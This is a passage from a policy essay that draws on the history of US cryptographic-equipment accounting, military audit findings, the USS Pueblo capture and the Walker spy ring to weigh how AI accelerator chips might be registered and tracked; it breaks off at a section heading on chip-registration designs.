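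The telephones were ordered more slowly than expected. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD-Wide Audit Report on the Secure Terminal Unit-III Program* (1990) counted about 80,000 on order by July 1988, or 16% of the planned half million. They cost about $272 million, or $3,400 each, well above the target. The government had therefore rewritten the rules long before it had to manage the volume it expected.

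The NSA also designed the telephone so that losing one would do less harm. A market survey it commissioned in December 1984 found that users in government and industry mainly wanted a telephone that was unclassified when unattended. The ignition key met this demand by holding one part of the telephone's cryptographic key while the other part stayed inside the telephone, so a thief who took only the telephone could not use its secure mode.

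The agency assumed that foreign governments would get hold of some telephones anyway, so it put a special coating on the chips to stop them from working out the secret encryption method. Each pair of telephones also generated a new key for every call, so someone who obtained one call's key could not use it to read earlier calls. The longer-lasting keys inside each telephone needed replacing only every one to three years, and users could replace them by calling a key management center. This removed much of the work of distributing keys to half a million users.

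### Cryptographic high value products

The government created a still lighter category, the cryptographic high value product (CHVP), in 2012. The Committee on National Security Systems' *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) states the aim as "less administrative burden and control" than CCIs and classified products require. A CHVP must have NSA approval, contain only unclassified components and use only unclassified encryption algorithms. It can protect information up to Secret, but Top Secret information normally still needs a CCI or classified equipment. The instruction gives two examples, the IPS-250 network encryptor and the RF-310M-HH handheld radio.

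| | CCI | CHVP |
|---|---|---|
| Records | COMSEC control system or an equivalent | Ordinary property system or COMSEC system |
| Shipping without a key | Approved couriers, mail services and carriers | Any method approved for similarly valuable goods, with tamper-evident packaging |
| Loss of an unkeyed device | Reportable COMSEC incident | Reported within the department, not to the NSA |
| Destruction without a key | On instructions from the COMSEC office (Navy) | As the department's head or a delegate directs |
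| Keys | Full COMSEC rules | Full COMSEC rules |

The largest change is that a department can track an unkeyed CHVP in the same database as its computers and military radios. It must protect the device at least as well as other expensive or sensitive equipment. Departments no longer have to report every missing device to the NSA, but they must still report any missing keyed device and any evidence that someone has stolen, sabotaged or tampered with an unkeyed one. The instruction is unclear about theft, though, because it also lists "known or suspected theft" of an unkeyed device among the incidents reported only within the department.

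The lighter category dropped the separate accounting channel but kept much of the control, including a record of custody. The Committee on National Security Systems requires departments to keep each product's status, location and condition up to date until they dispose of it, and to maintain an auditable record of transactions. Departments can ship the products only to authorised organisations. A state government, hospital or power company that wants to use one to exchange national security information needs a federal sponsor, which obtains the product and the keys, trains the users and signs an agreement with them.

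The 2012 instruction also mentions combinations of two or more commercial security products, layered according to NSA guidance. An NSA-approved combination can replace a single government-certified device. Neither the combination nor its parts count as CHVPs unless the NSA has approved a part individually, so an ordinary commercial product does not come under the CHVP accounting rules just because it is bought for a layered system. The protection comes from the arrangement of the layers, so there may be little reason to track each product as a cryptographic device.

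### Whether volume or design loosened the rules

This history may show that strict accounting is relaxed when there are too many devices to track, or that better design made a lost device less harmful and strict accounting no longer worth the trouble. The 1985 article supports both readings. The NSA worried about handling half a million telephones, and it introduced the ignition key partly so that people could leave the phones unattended. Volume and user demand gave the agency a reason to relax the rules, and the design made it safer to do so.

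The treatment of keys suggests that a heavy workload was not enough by itself to bring lighter controls. Staff at accounts that held months' worth of paper keys complained bitterly about the work, yet the Navy tightened the handling rules in the 1980s. The 2012 instruction left keys under full COMSEC control even when the device that used them moved to an ordinary property system. A stolen key can expose secret messages, so the government kept the controls despite the work and looked for ways to automate them.

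Serial-number accounting continued even as the numbers grew. The Air Force still tracked each STU-III by serial number in 1998, and the Navy was still inventorying several hundred thousand COMSEC items in 2010, though this doesn't show how accurate the records were. The CHVP category also doesn't seem to have been a response to rising numbers. A product qualifies because it contains nothing classified, regardless of how many the government buys, and the instruction doesn't mention an increase. But the stated aim was to save administrative work, so the accounting must have seemed like too much work for what it protected.

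The number of AI accelerators would also create pressure for lighter accounting, but accelerators have no equivalent of the unkeyed state that limits the risk from a lost cryptographic device. A government could relax chip accounting on the same grounds only if accelerators were first designed to stop working, or lose most of their value, when they reached unauthorized users.

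## What auditors found when they checked the records

Auditors can check COMSEC records against the equipment in two directions. They can start with an entry and look for the device, which exposes missing items, or start with a device on a shelf and look for its entry, which exposes unrecorded ones.

Suppose a chip registry lists 1,000 accelerators at a data center and an inspector can confirm only 900. Some of the other 100 may be in their racks under mistyped serial numbers, which is a record error. Some may be in a hall where the annual inventory is overdue. The rest may be losses, meaning that someone has searched and found neither the chips nor a document explaining where they went. Only the losses point to diversion, and even they may have an innocent explanation, but an audit could describe all 100 as "unaccounted for".

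### Audits of encryption equipment

The Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), has examined CCIs at least twice. In March 1994 it issued an audit of how they were accounted for and transported, but restricted the report to official use. Only a short summary of its *Evaluation of the DoD's Handling, Controlling, and Accounting of Controlled Cryptographic Items* (2024) is public.

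For the 2024 evaluation, the inspectors reviewed the policies of the department's seven central offices of record and requested data on accounts, inventories and incidents. In February and March 2024 they visited five sites in Hawaii and South Korea, where they interviewed staff and watched how units stored and shipped the equipment. The units came under three of the seven offices: Army, Navy and Defense Intelligence Agency. The inspectors concluded that all seven offices complied with national and departmental instructions, and they made no recommendations.

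This is the most favourable public evidence about the CCI system, but it mainly concerns compliance with policy. The summary does not give the number of devices the department holds or has lost, or the number of late inventories. It also does not describe a test in which inspectors chose serial numbers from the records and looked for the devices. The offices under review judged much of the full report too sensitive to release. The evaluation did not cover the government's 15 other central offices, which are outside the Defense Department.

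*The Army's Communications Security audit and inspection program* (Hernandez, 2025) describes a team of nine civilian auditors who travel the world to audit the Army's COMSEC accounts every two years. The auditors count all the keys and equipment in an account, review its records and check how the unit stores the material. According to *COMSEC Account Audits*, an older Army training text, the count includes devices that the custodian has issued to users, and the auditors may arrive unannounced.

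Hernandez writes that the most common findings include inaccurate destruction records, weak physical security, failure to account for material, missing or badly documented inventories, and poor control over who enters COMSEC facilities. Hernandez doesn't say how often each occurs, and "failure to account" could mean anything from an unfiled receipt to a missing encryptor.

The auditors' findings go into an annual assessment for Army headquarters, so the Army probably knows, or could work out, what share of the devices in its COMSEC accounts its auditors failed to find. But that figure would leave out the many CCIs that the Army tracks through ordinary property books.

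Army auditors also audited CCIs outside the COMSEC accounts. The U.S. Army's *Retrograde of Sensitive Equipment and Materiel, Afghanistan* (2014) covered the accountability, security and disposal of CCIs during the withdrawal from Afghanistan ("retrograde" is the military's term for moving equipment out of a theater). The auditors worked in Army units and in the yards where departing units turned in their equipment. DoD OIG audited the same kind of yard at about the same time and found serious problems.

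### Equipment yards in Afghanistan

Units going home from Afghanistan handed over their equipment at yards in Bagram and Kandahar. Staff there took responsibility for it and either held it for arriving units or prepared it for shipment to the United States. The yards handled vehicles, weapons and electronics as well as encryption devices, so DoD OIG's findings are about sensitive equipment in general.

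In April 2013, auditors for DoD OIG's *The Army Needs To Improve Property Accountability and Contractor Oversight* (2014) searched the yards for equipment that two Army databases listed as present, and could not find about 37% of it. The Army reported accumulated losses of $586.8 million at the yards between May 2012 and May 2013. The auditors attributed this partly to a lack of resources. The brigade in charge later hired people with property accounting experience and reduced the number of items each of them was responsible for.

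DoD OIG's *The Army Needs to Improve the Processes for Reporting Inventory Losses* (2014) reviewed the files of the ten highest-value loss investigations that the brigade closed in fiscal year 2013. These covered 15,600 missing items worth about $419.5 million. Army policy recommended completing an investigation within 75 days, but the ten averaged 318 days, and one took 756.

The brigade was slow to open investigations mainly because its officials didn't think the equipment was lost. A former commander said the unofficial motto was "it's in country somewhere". Staff searched hundreds of shipping containers when they should have been opening an investigation, and some investigators then spent their time searching too. They found some of the equipment this way. Officials also said that some people who had signed for equipment kept quiet about known losses until they were about to leave the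 country. The Army held nobody financially responsible for any of the ten losses.

A data-center manager who finds chips missing would have similar reasons to keep looking and put off the report. In Afghanistan, the delay made recovery less likely, because witnesses went home and any thief had more time. The brigade hoped the equipment would turn up when bases closed, but by May 2014 it had recovered only a fraction of the items reported lost between 2006 and 2010.

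The loss reports also had errors. One form listed 55 missing items but gave serial numbers for only two. The other 53 were worth more than $800,000, and nobody could have matched them to the report if they had turned up. Reviewers missed the omission because they concentrated on whether the evidence was strong enough to make someone pay for the loss.

The brigade also recorded missing equipment as found without anyone having seen it. In one investigation, an officer restored more than $1.6 million of property to the books because it appeared in Army databases. By May 2014, a task force had located about 169,000 previously missing items through database searches. The DoD OIG auditors objected that these databases included the two that had done so badly in the 2013 test, and recommended that someone physically locate each item. The brigade's commander replied that the databases were accurate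 and that sending investigators to look would be expensive and, within Afghanistan, dangerous. The operators of a chip registry might be tempted to do the same, because finding a serial number in another company's file is much cheaper than finding the chip.

DoD OIG did not publish how many of the missing items were CCIs, but its auditors saw some CCIs stored poorly. At Bagram in December 2013, they found radios worth $8,269 each, with the inventory code for CCIs, on the floor of a locked warehouse. Army rules required a second barrier, such as a locked cage or container. The brigade had corrected this by the time the auditors returned in May 2014. It had also assigned five experienced officers solely to investigate losses, and cut the length of investigations from an average of 62 days to between 25 and 28.

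### Navy shipments written off as lost

Staff in Afghanistan were reluctant to admit that anything was lost. In the 1990s, by contrast, the Navy wrote off as lost shipments that had arrived.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), then the name of Congress's audit agency, studied Navy property in transit between warehouses, repair shops, suppliers and users. The property included communications equipment, but GAO's *Defense Inventory* (1999) does not describe any of it as CCIs. According to the report, the Navy wrote off more than $3 billion of this property in three fiscal years. An office in Philadelphia was responsible for about $2.5 billion of that, almost 8% of the value of the warehouse stock it had in transit over the period. In fiscal 1997, the office lost track of 30,314 shipments of warehouse stock, more than 8,000 of which contained military technology that needed protection, such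 as missile launchers and night-vision devices.

GAO then tried to trace some of the shipments.

| Sample | Shipments traced | Arrived | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments listed as going to users, with no receipt on file (1999) | 92 | 87 | 4 with no evidence of delivery, 1 never sent |
| Shipments that the Navy could not account for in the 1999 review (2000) | 64 | 58 | 6 with too little paperwork to trace |

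GAO's *Breakdown of In-Transit Inventory Process Leaves It Vulnerable to Fraud* (2000) reports no evidence of theft in the shipments its investigators reviewed. They visited depots and a contractor and contacted other repair firms. The discrepancies mostly had mundane causes. One repair firm reported a receipt with one wrong digit in the document number, so the Navy's system never matched it to the shipment and the Navy wrote the shipment off. In the 1999 sample, 28 acknowledgments did not reach Philadelphia because the Navy was still using codes that the Defense Department had replaced.

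Some repair firms and an Army depot were not required to report receipts. For shipments to them, the Navy periodically ran a program that marked old shipments as received, without any evidence that they had been. The Navy recorded some shipments as lost because staff forgot to run the program or it didn't work. When the program did work, it could hide a real loss. In a separate case, the Philadelphia office assumed that a user had received a shipment worth $606,330, but the depot had never sent it.

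Proof that a shipment had arrived also did not show that its contents were still there. Staff at a San Diego depot had signed for nine of the 58 shipments that arrived, some of which contained classified equipment, but the depot could not show that it had stored them properly. GAO found no fraud but concluded that the process was vulnerable to it.

Wrongly recording equipment as lost can also cost money. The Navy wrote off 67 generators worth $593,620 that had reached a repair firm in Singapore. In October 1999, it bought 88 more for $1.2 million and began the process of buying another 145. GAO could not say whether the write-off had led to these purchases.

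The Navy responded by assigning more people to track down receipts. GAO's *Navy In-Transit Inventory Initiatives* describes a "Brute Force" team that reported resolving 1,328 unconfirmed receipts, worth $547.2 million, during part of fiscal 2000. The Navy also began holding the commanding officer of the last traceable holder responsible for missing classified items. That officer had to prove the item had been shipped or received, or open a formal investigation.

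Records still contain errors. The U.S. Army's *Build readiness through auditing success* lists errors in serial numbers and stock numbers among the Army's greatest challenges in getting a clean audit, and urges commanders to check the number on the item itself. Military Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024) reports that U.S. European Command, two parts of Special Operations Command and the Defense Department's IT agency kept inaccurate inventories of classified mobile devices. A chip registry that relied on thousands of companies to type in serial numbers would probably generate many false alarms, which investigators would have to clear before they could concentrate on smuggling.

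### Equipment held by foreign governments

When the United States transfers military equipment to another government, the recipient agrees in writing to conditions on how it will use, store and protect the equipment. It also needs the State Department's consent before passing the equipment to anyone else. The most sensitive items come under a stricter regime called enhanced end-use monitoring. For these items, the agreements provide for American security checks of storage sites, and for an inventory by serial number within 90 days of arrival and every year after that.

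COMSEC equipment is on the list for enhanced monitoring, but the NSA manages and controls it, including some that is built into weapons. As of June 2023, the Defense Department had not recorded any as sent to Ukraine under the program, so the audits of monitoring there cover missiles, launchers, small attack drones and night-vision devices. They are still relevant to AI chips because they show what happens when a government tries to track serial-numbered equipment that someone else holds in another country.

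DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024) valued the monitored items in Ukraine at $1.699 billion as of June 2, 2023. Items worth $1.005 billion, or 59%, were overdue for an inventory. The evaluators did not investigate whether anyone had diverted them.

The war explains much of the backlog. American staff left Kyiv in February 2022, and the military suspended inspections while thousands of new items arrived. The department had no procedures for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022. Many items went to the front within days of arriving, and officials said there was no safe way to count them there. Counting was safer at the supply hubs in Poland, but they had too few staff. In March 2023, one location had a single American government employee from the monitoring office and three local staff.

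The evaluators sampled 174 items that entered the database between October 2022 and February 2023, after the department introduced barcode scanners. American staff had counted 27% of them before they entered Ukraine and 9% inside the country. Ukrainian forces had counted another 42%, and nobody had counted the remaining 22%. Results were much worse for items that arrived earlier. Nobody had counted 121 of the 129 reusable launcher parts in another sample, even though these parts should have survived firing.

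But some items that the database listed as overdue had been checked. Staff had scanned 14 of the 174 items without the results reaching the database. The database had the wrong date for the next inventory of 73 of the 174, and a brief look at other entries found due dates in 1970 and 2043. GAO had reported the same kind of fault in 2019. Ukrainian forces had also reported how many missiles they had fired but not which ones, so thousands of fired missiles were still listed as overdue.

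The database was also missing items. In March 2022, the Army emailed the serial numbers of a batch of Stinger gripstocks, the reusable firing units for a shoulder-launched missile. The office that ran the database overlooked the email and didn't enter the numbers until 14 months later. Ukraine was slow to report losses too. Five reports, covering 44 lost or destroyed night-vision devices, arrived an average of 246 days after the event.

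The department's acting policy chief objected to the evaluators' findings, arguing that the United States could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was complying with its obligations and that completely accurate, real-time inventories were impractical during a war. This is a fair point about the standard, but the overlooked email and the wrong due dates were mistakes in an American office and had little to do with the danger at the front.

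The situation had improved considerably by the time of DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024).

| Date | Share of monitored items overdue for inventory |
|---|---|
| February 10, 2023 | 87% |
| June 2, 2023 | 60% |
| July 12, 2023 | 56% |
| May 31, 2024 | 12% |

Over the last year of this period, the value of overdue items fell from $1 billion to $200 million, although the value of all monitored items in Ukraine rose to $2.61 billion. The drop seems to be due mostly to the Ukrainian forces' quarterly reports, which now listed items by serial number. American staff compared these reports with the database, corrected discrepancies and removed items that Ukraine had fired or lost. Some of the fall in the overdue rate therefore came from better records of fired and lost items rather than from counting more of the remaining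 ones. Most of the items still overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and the evaluators thought Ukraine had probably fired many of them.

Relying on the recipient's reports made the work manageable but carried risks. Ukrainian forces reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired, then later listed them as on hand. Battlefield confusion could easily explain this, but a chip registry's operators would need to investigate any serial number that reappeared after a company had reported the chip destroyed.

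Transfers from other countries were the most persistent problem. Several governments gave Ukraine American-made weapons from their own stocks, with the State Department's permission. In 2024, the database had no inventory information for 30% of these weapons. The State and Defense Departments had not agreed on who should notify the American offices in the donor country and Ukraine, so a weapon could remain on the donor's list after it had gone to Ukraine. Private companies that sold used AI chips abroad would have less reason than allied governments to report a transfer.

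Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) covers a similar audit of monitored equipment in Israel. In November 2024, the Pentagon had records for only 44% of it. Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in the country, but war does not explain the whole gap, since the figure was only 69% before the war in Gaza began. According to the Dayton Daily News, the auditors made four recommendations, one of which the Pentagon blacked out completely. In response to the others, officials updated the status of items in their records and agreed to carry out inspections, remotely if necessary.

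### Why there is no national loss rate

There does not appear to be a public loss rate for CCIs. Calculating one would require knowing how many devices the government had on its books, how many went missing in a given period, and how many later turned up. Much of this information probably exists, because the Defense Department's inspectors collected data on CCI inventories and incidents from all seven of the department's central offices for their 2024 evaluation. They did not publish any totals.

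Write-offs would be a poor measure of losses. The Navy's write-off reports also cover transfers to the Army, so counting them would exaggerate the losses. Recorded losses can also be too low, because they fall when an officer "finds" a device in a database, whether or not the device still exists.

Samples that auditors choose for risk or convenience can't provide a reliable loss rate either. DoD OIG's auditors picked the ten most expensive of 49 closed loss files in Afghanistan. That was a sensible way to study how the Army handled large losses, but it doesn't show how often the Army loses equipment. In the Navy case, the write-offs taken at face value mean that the Philadelphia office lost almost 8% of its warehouse stock in transit. GAO established what had happened to all but six of the 64 shipments it followed up. If the same proportion of all the write-offs were unexplained, the unexplained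 share of the stock would be about 0.7%. But GAO chose the 64 partly by location, so nobody can safely apply its result to the rest, and the true rate could be well above or below 0.7%.

A random sample would solve this problem. If inspectors chose 300 accelerators at random from a registry and found every one, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the registered chips were missing, even if the registry held millions. A random sample would be much less useful for catching smugglers. If 5,000 chips had disappeared from a registry of five million, a sample of 300 would have only about one chance in four of including any of them. Inspectors would do better to visit suspicious buyers, but could not use those visits to estimate how many chips were missing overall.

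## Loss reporting, and cases of capture and espionage

When a custodian reports a missing encryptor that held a key, everyone who shares that key may have to stop using it until they receive a new key. The government therefore has rules on who must report a loss, who judges the damage and what happens next.

Two Cold War cases show how such rules can fail. In 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, and the US government knew about the loss almost immediately. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, and the people he recruited sold copies of keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years, and no inventory exposed them. The government created the CCI category only two months before the FBI arrested Walker in 1985, so both cases concern the wider COMSEC system.

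### Reporting an incident

A COMSEC incident is any event that endangers COMSEC material or the traffic it protects. Older rules call it an "insecurity". The Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988), which sets rules for contractors, divides incidents into three classes.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | A missing device or key; an item that is listed as destroyed but still exists; a package with signs of tampering |
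| Personnel | Espionage, defection or enemy capture of someone with access to keys; theft; falsified records |
| Cryptographic | Use of an expired or compromised key; repairs by unqualified staff; messages sent with faulty equipment |

Theft is a personnel incident and an unexplained loss is a physical one, so an incident may change class during an investigation. A chip registry that required reports only of missing accelerators would cover little more than the physical class. The other two classes include betrayal by trusted people and misuse of equipment, which an inventory count may not reveal.

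Under the contractor rules, anyone who handles COMSEC material must immediately report any incident, including a missing CCI or key, to the company's security officer, who must promptly pass the report on. The Defense Department wanted an "uninhibited flow of information", so people cannot be punished simply for making a report. Normally only gross negligence or a deliberate act should lead to discipline. A company that expected a fine for every missing accelerator might stay silent, as some people did about lost equipment in Afghanistan.

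Under the Navy's 2017 rules, the response to a missing device depends partly on whether it held a key. If it did, the report must identify both the device and the key, and it goes to the controlling authority, the organisation that manages the key. The NSA acts on all cryptographic and personnel incidents, and on physical incidents that involve tampering, sabotage or covert entry. The unit's superiors and its audit team receive copies of the report, as do naval criminal investigators if classified material is missing.

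A loss report must state when someone last saw the item, what the unit has done to find it, and whether it could have been thrown out with the rubbish. If the item was lost at sea, the unit also estimates the depth of the water and the chance that an unfriendly country could salvage the item. Every report gives the dates of the account's last audit and self-assessment. An evaluating authority, normally the fleet command for a ship and the Navy's COMSEC office for a shore station, can order a final report, which is due within 30 days of the first.

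The authority decides on the balance of the evidence whether there has been a "compromise". The Naval Communications Security Material System concedes that this judgment is often subjective, even for experienced evaluators who have all the facts. Under its guidance, a lost key counts as compromised. A key that is later found still counts as compromised unless the unit can be sure it was secure the whole time.

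The guidance is more lenient about people. When someone with access to keys is absent without permission, the unit must inventory everything that person could have reached, but it treats the keys as uncompromised unless it finds signs of theft, loss or defection. An inventory is a reasonable way to find out whether a deserter took a key, though it would not show whether the deserter had copied one.

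The remedy for a compromised key is to replace it for everyone who uses it, as happened across the theater in the Gulf War. When an unkeyed device goes missing, the appropriate response is to search for it and investigate the loss.

### The capture of USS Pueblo

North Korea captured the Pueblo on January 23, 1968. Before the ship left Japan, the Navy's command there had told the crew to unload any cryptographic material they did not need. They were supposed to keep ten encryption devices, 15 key lists and six books of key cards, with keys covering January to March. According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), the ship carried 22 key lists and 36 books of key cards. The surplus included keys from November and December 1967 that the crew should already have destroyed.

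Some of the authorised equipment was unnecessary too. The command had told the ship to keep four KG-14s, devices used for the Navy's fleet broadcasts, but to unload the keys needed to operate them.

| Device | Number | Purpose | Condition at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-47 | 1 | Encrypting messages before transmission | Badly smashed, but possibly repairable |
| KW-7 | 2 | Encrypting teletype traffic | One smashed; one repairable except for its plug boards |
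| KWR-37 | 3 | Receiving an intelligence broadcast | Circuit boards broken; one cabinet almost intact |
| KG-14 | 4 | Sending and receiving fleet broadcasts | Parts knocked off the boards; two chassis undamaged |

The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the devices. They used sledgehammers, a fire axe and smaller hammers, but left most of the pieces on the deck and threw only a few circuit boards overboard. They did not have time to destroy the spare parts. By the time they got to the second KW-7, the North Koreans had boarded and nobody could find a sledgehammer or an axe. NSA thought it highly probable that North Korea could assemble at least one working unit of every model except the KL-47.

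The destruction of the keys also went badly. Most of them were in a safe outside the officers' wardroom, but the emergency plan did not assign anyone to empty it. The custodian arrived about ten minutes after the order to destroy everything. Several sailors then helped tear up the papers and burn them in waste cans, but stopped when North Korean fire wounded some of them. The sailors were unfamiliar with cryptographic documents and could not say afterwards which ones they had destroyed. Investigators could confirm the destruction of only three documents, which the crew had tied to a toolbox and thrown into the sea. They had to assume North Korea had the rest.

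The United States responded quickly. On January 24 it told everyone using the ship's current keys for the three main systems to stop. Users of some less important tactical codes had to keep their messages to a minimum until replacements arrived on March 1.

| Keys on board | American response | Messages at risk |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 1967 | No review for about 11 months | Those sent with these keys in either month |
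| January 1968 | Order to stop using the main keys on January 24 | Those sent with these keys from January 1 to 24 |
| Later months | Replacement before use | None |

NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, an early assessment, predicted that even if North Korea had captured everything intact, it could read only the few messages sent to and from the ship. This was too optimistic because officials did not know about the old keys, which many other ships and stations had also used, including for eight of the Navy's fleet broadcasts in November. Anyone with the keys and recordings of those broadcasts might be able to read messages to ships far from Korea. The 1969 assessment concluded that North Korea could not have intercepted and stored so much traffic, but that the Soviet Union could have, and that it might have obtained the keys.

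The Navy's central office of record had mailed the Pueblo a list of old keys to destroy, but the post office returned it. Navy rules required custodians to destroy keys by the 15th of the following month even if the list did not arrive, so officials wrongly assumed that the ship's experienced custodian had done so. They learned of the mistake only when they questioned the crew after its release in December 1968. By then it was far too late to protect the messages, but an earlier review could have shown which secrets were at risk.

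Officials had treated the existence of a rule as evidence that someone had followed it. The operators of a chip registry could make the same mistake if they automatically removed accelerators from its records at the end of their expected working lives. Some of the chips might still be running, and investigators would have an incomplete list if a data center were seized or robbed.

NSA partly blamed the extra material for the damage, because the crew might have destroyed more of the important items if there had been less to destroy. The 1988 contractor rules addressed several of the problems on the Pueblo. Companies had to hold as little COMSEC material as possible and, in a hostile emergency, destroy old keys before current and future ones. The Defense Department recommended drills every three months and a set of tools reserved for emergency destruction, including a hammer, a chisel and an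 axe or sledgehammer. It ranked an accurate report of what had been destroyed second in importance only to the destruction itself.

NSA had expected to lose some equipment. Howard Barlow, its head of communications security, told Pentagon research officials that the military should assume an enemy would occasionally capture tactical devices. According to NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, he saw no need for an emergency hardware change because security depended on keys that changed daily.

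The loss of the designs still did some harm. NSA's director, General Marshall Carter, told a House subcommittee that the designs could help communist countries predict future American devices and improve their own. Better Soviet encryption would make it harder for the United States to read Soviet messages. North Korean interrogators also questioned the ship's technicians at length. NSA estimated that this saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis, but they could eventually have learned the same things from the captured equipment and manuals.

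### The Walker spy ring

USNI News (2014) dates Walker's first theft to October 1967, although other accounts put his first contact with the Soviets in January 1968. He was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. He photocopied a document, put the copy in his pocket, and drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day.

Walker had regular access to keys through his work as a communications operator and cryptographic technician. He recruited Jerry Whitworth, who did similar work in the Navy and kept supplying keys after Walker retired in 1976. He also recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael, who stole Navy documents. The ring sold keys for the KW-7, the KW-37 broadcast system, the KL-47 and several other devices. Walker received more than $1 million and Whitworth about $400,000.

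Walker and Whitworth were among the people the Navy trusted to destroy keys. When a set of key cards expired, the person responsible for it had 72 hours to destroy it. Walker and Whitworth copied the cards before destroying them as required. Every few months, Walker left the copies at a prearranged place for a Soviet agent to collect.

An auditor would have found every card in the safe before the cards expired, and an accurate report of their destruction a week later. Even a witness to the destruction might have noticed nothing if the cards had been copied earlier. The copies had no serial numbers in the Navy's records, so an inventory would have found nothing missing.

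Laura Heath, a US Army major, studied the weaknesses that Walker exploited in the Navy's fleet broadcasts. *Masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005) describes her work as a master's thesis for the Army's Command and General Staff College. In her abstract, which Schneier reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009), she concludes that the Navy's auditing methods could not detect illicit copying "even in theory". More frequent audits would therefore not have helped to detect it.

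Heath also found that far too many people had access to keys. Background investigations of staff were cursory, often late and based largely on hunches. Several organisations shared responsibility for security, which left gaps between them. Stricter vetting and fewer people with access might have reduced the risk, but neither would have let auditors detect a copy.

NSA had some warning that there might be a spy. It learned that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, with 20 agents working on North Americans alone. A committee led by David Boak, then NSA's head of communications security, concluded that keys were highly vulnerable. But these warnings did not lead investigators to Walker. He came to the FBI's attention only when his former wife, Barbara, reported him in November 1984. The FBI did nothing at first, but agents in Norfolk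 later took up the case and tapped his telephones. In May 1985 they followed him to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of documents, and arrested him that night.

Personnel records could not identify a spy, but they helped once the FBI had a suspect. Agents obtained Walker's Navy file and asked NSA to interpret it. NSA found that he had had access to a huge number of keys and devices, which gave investigators an idea of how much he could have sold.

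The two cases may also be connected. There is strong indirect evidence, but no direct proof, that the Soviet Union obtained a KW-7 from the Pueblo and used it with Walker's keys to read recorded messages. In 1969 NSA considered it unlikely but possible that an enemy would obtain keys to use with the captured equipment. The emergency key change in January 1968 limited the use of keys taken from the ship, but it could not protect the later keys that Walker sold, which the government did not know it needed to replace.

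Nobody outside Russia seems to know how many messages the Soviets read. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected briefly in 1985, claimed that thousands of people worked on the material and decrypted more than a million messages. In 1994 a Russian source who claimed to have led the work said that he had only 25 people and that their daily output was low. Since Walker delivered most keys months after they expired, the Soviets would generally have been reading old messages.

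The Navy probably limited the damage by using separate keys for different groups. Its signals intelligence units had their own keys, which nobody in the ring had clearance to handle. Most other ships shared two basic networks, one for the Atlantic and one for the Pacific. After the arrests the Navy divided its networks further, so that one leaked key would expose less traffic.

The case also led to a 1988 decision to emphasise two-person control of keys, the kind of rule that Marine Corps officers found burdensome in the Gulf. Two-person control can still fail if a spy recruits a colleague, as Walker did. NSA also sped up the move to electronic keys and used polygraph tests more widely. The Navy now treats unauthorised copying of a key as a physical incident, and a unit that reports one must say whether it suspects espionage.

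### Custody and use

COMSEC accounts show who has custody of an item but not what that person does with it. In another spy case from 1985, Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst, carried classified documents out of his office and gave them to Israel. His Israeli contacts copied the documents that the Navy tracked individually so that he could return them, but did not copy the others. Document accounting therefore changed how the spies worked but did not stop them. A record of use exposed Pollard, whose commander became suspicious after learning that he had been searching computer databases for material unrelated to his job.

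Unlike a key, an accelerator can't be photocopied, so if someone steals one from a data center, a proper inventory should eventually show that it is missing. But an owner could rent a registered accelerator to a barred customer over the internet while the chip stayed in its rack, and an inspector could check every serial number and find nothing wrong. Detecting this would require information about the customers or their computing work, and collecting that is much more intrusive than counting hardware.

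Copying could still undermine location checks, which rely on a secret key inside the chip to sign its replies. If someone extracted the key and loaded it into another device, that device might be able to pass the check in place of the missing chip. The result would then match the registry, and both would be wrong. Only a physical inspection, or some other sign that two devices were using the same key, would probably expose the fraud.

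Two famous cases cannot show how often such failures happen. Calculating the rate of key copying requires knowing how many people had access to the keys and how many of them made copies. Audits cannot determine how many people made copies, and Walker might never have been detected if his former wife had not reported him.

### Remedies after a loss

The government can do more about a lost encryptor than about a diverted accelerator.

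| | Encryption device and its keys | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Search and investigation | Search and investigation |
| Preventing further use | Other users change their keys | Possible only if the chip depends on a renewable licence |
| Harm that remains | Old messages may be readable; rivals can study the design | The new holder has its computing power for the rest of its working life |

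Most of the harm from a lost key comes from exposing messages sent before the key is changed, so a prompt report helps by letting the key's other users protect their next messages. A diverted accelerator does nearly all its harm after it goes missing, because its new owner can use it for years. Reporting the loss promptly gives investigators a better chance of finding the accelerator before it leaves the country, but does not stop it from working if they fail.

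A renewable licence could make the two cases more alike. The accelerator would periodically need a new digitally signed permission, and would stop working or slow down without one. If the owner reported the accelerator missing, the issuer could refuse to renew its licence. The new holder could still use it until the current licence expired. A shorter licence would therefore limit the damage more, but it would also make legitimate users more dependent on the issuer.

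The capture of the Pueblo suggests one weakness in this idea. Its crew had less than an hour to destroy their equipment, and North Korea could then study what remained for as long as it liked. Smugglers would also have plenty of time to look for a way around the licence check. Understanding a KW-7 did not give an enemy other users' keys, but disabling the licence check could restore an accelerator's full value.

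The Walker case suggests another risk. Whoever issued the licences would hold secret signing keys, and an insider who copied one might be able to authorise missing chips without changing the registry. These keys would need the kind of protection that the government gives to keying material, although there would be far fewer keys than accelerators to protect.

False alarms would also do more harm with AI chips. If the Navy replaces a key that was never compromised, its users lose some time but can continue with the new one. An issuer that cuts off an accelerator because of a mistyped serial number could interrupt a legitimate customer's work. Most of the Navy shipments that GAO traced had arrived even though the records suggested otherwise, so an issuer would need to check a loss report before acting on it. If the accelerator had in fact been smuggled, the smuggler could keep using it during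 the check.

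## Designs and bills for registering AI chips

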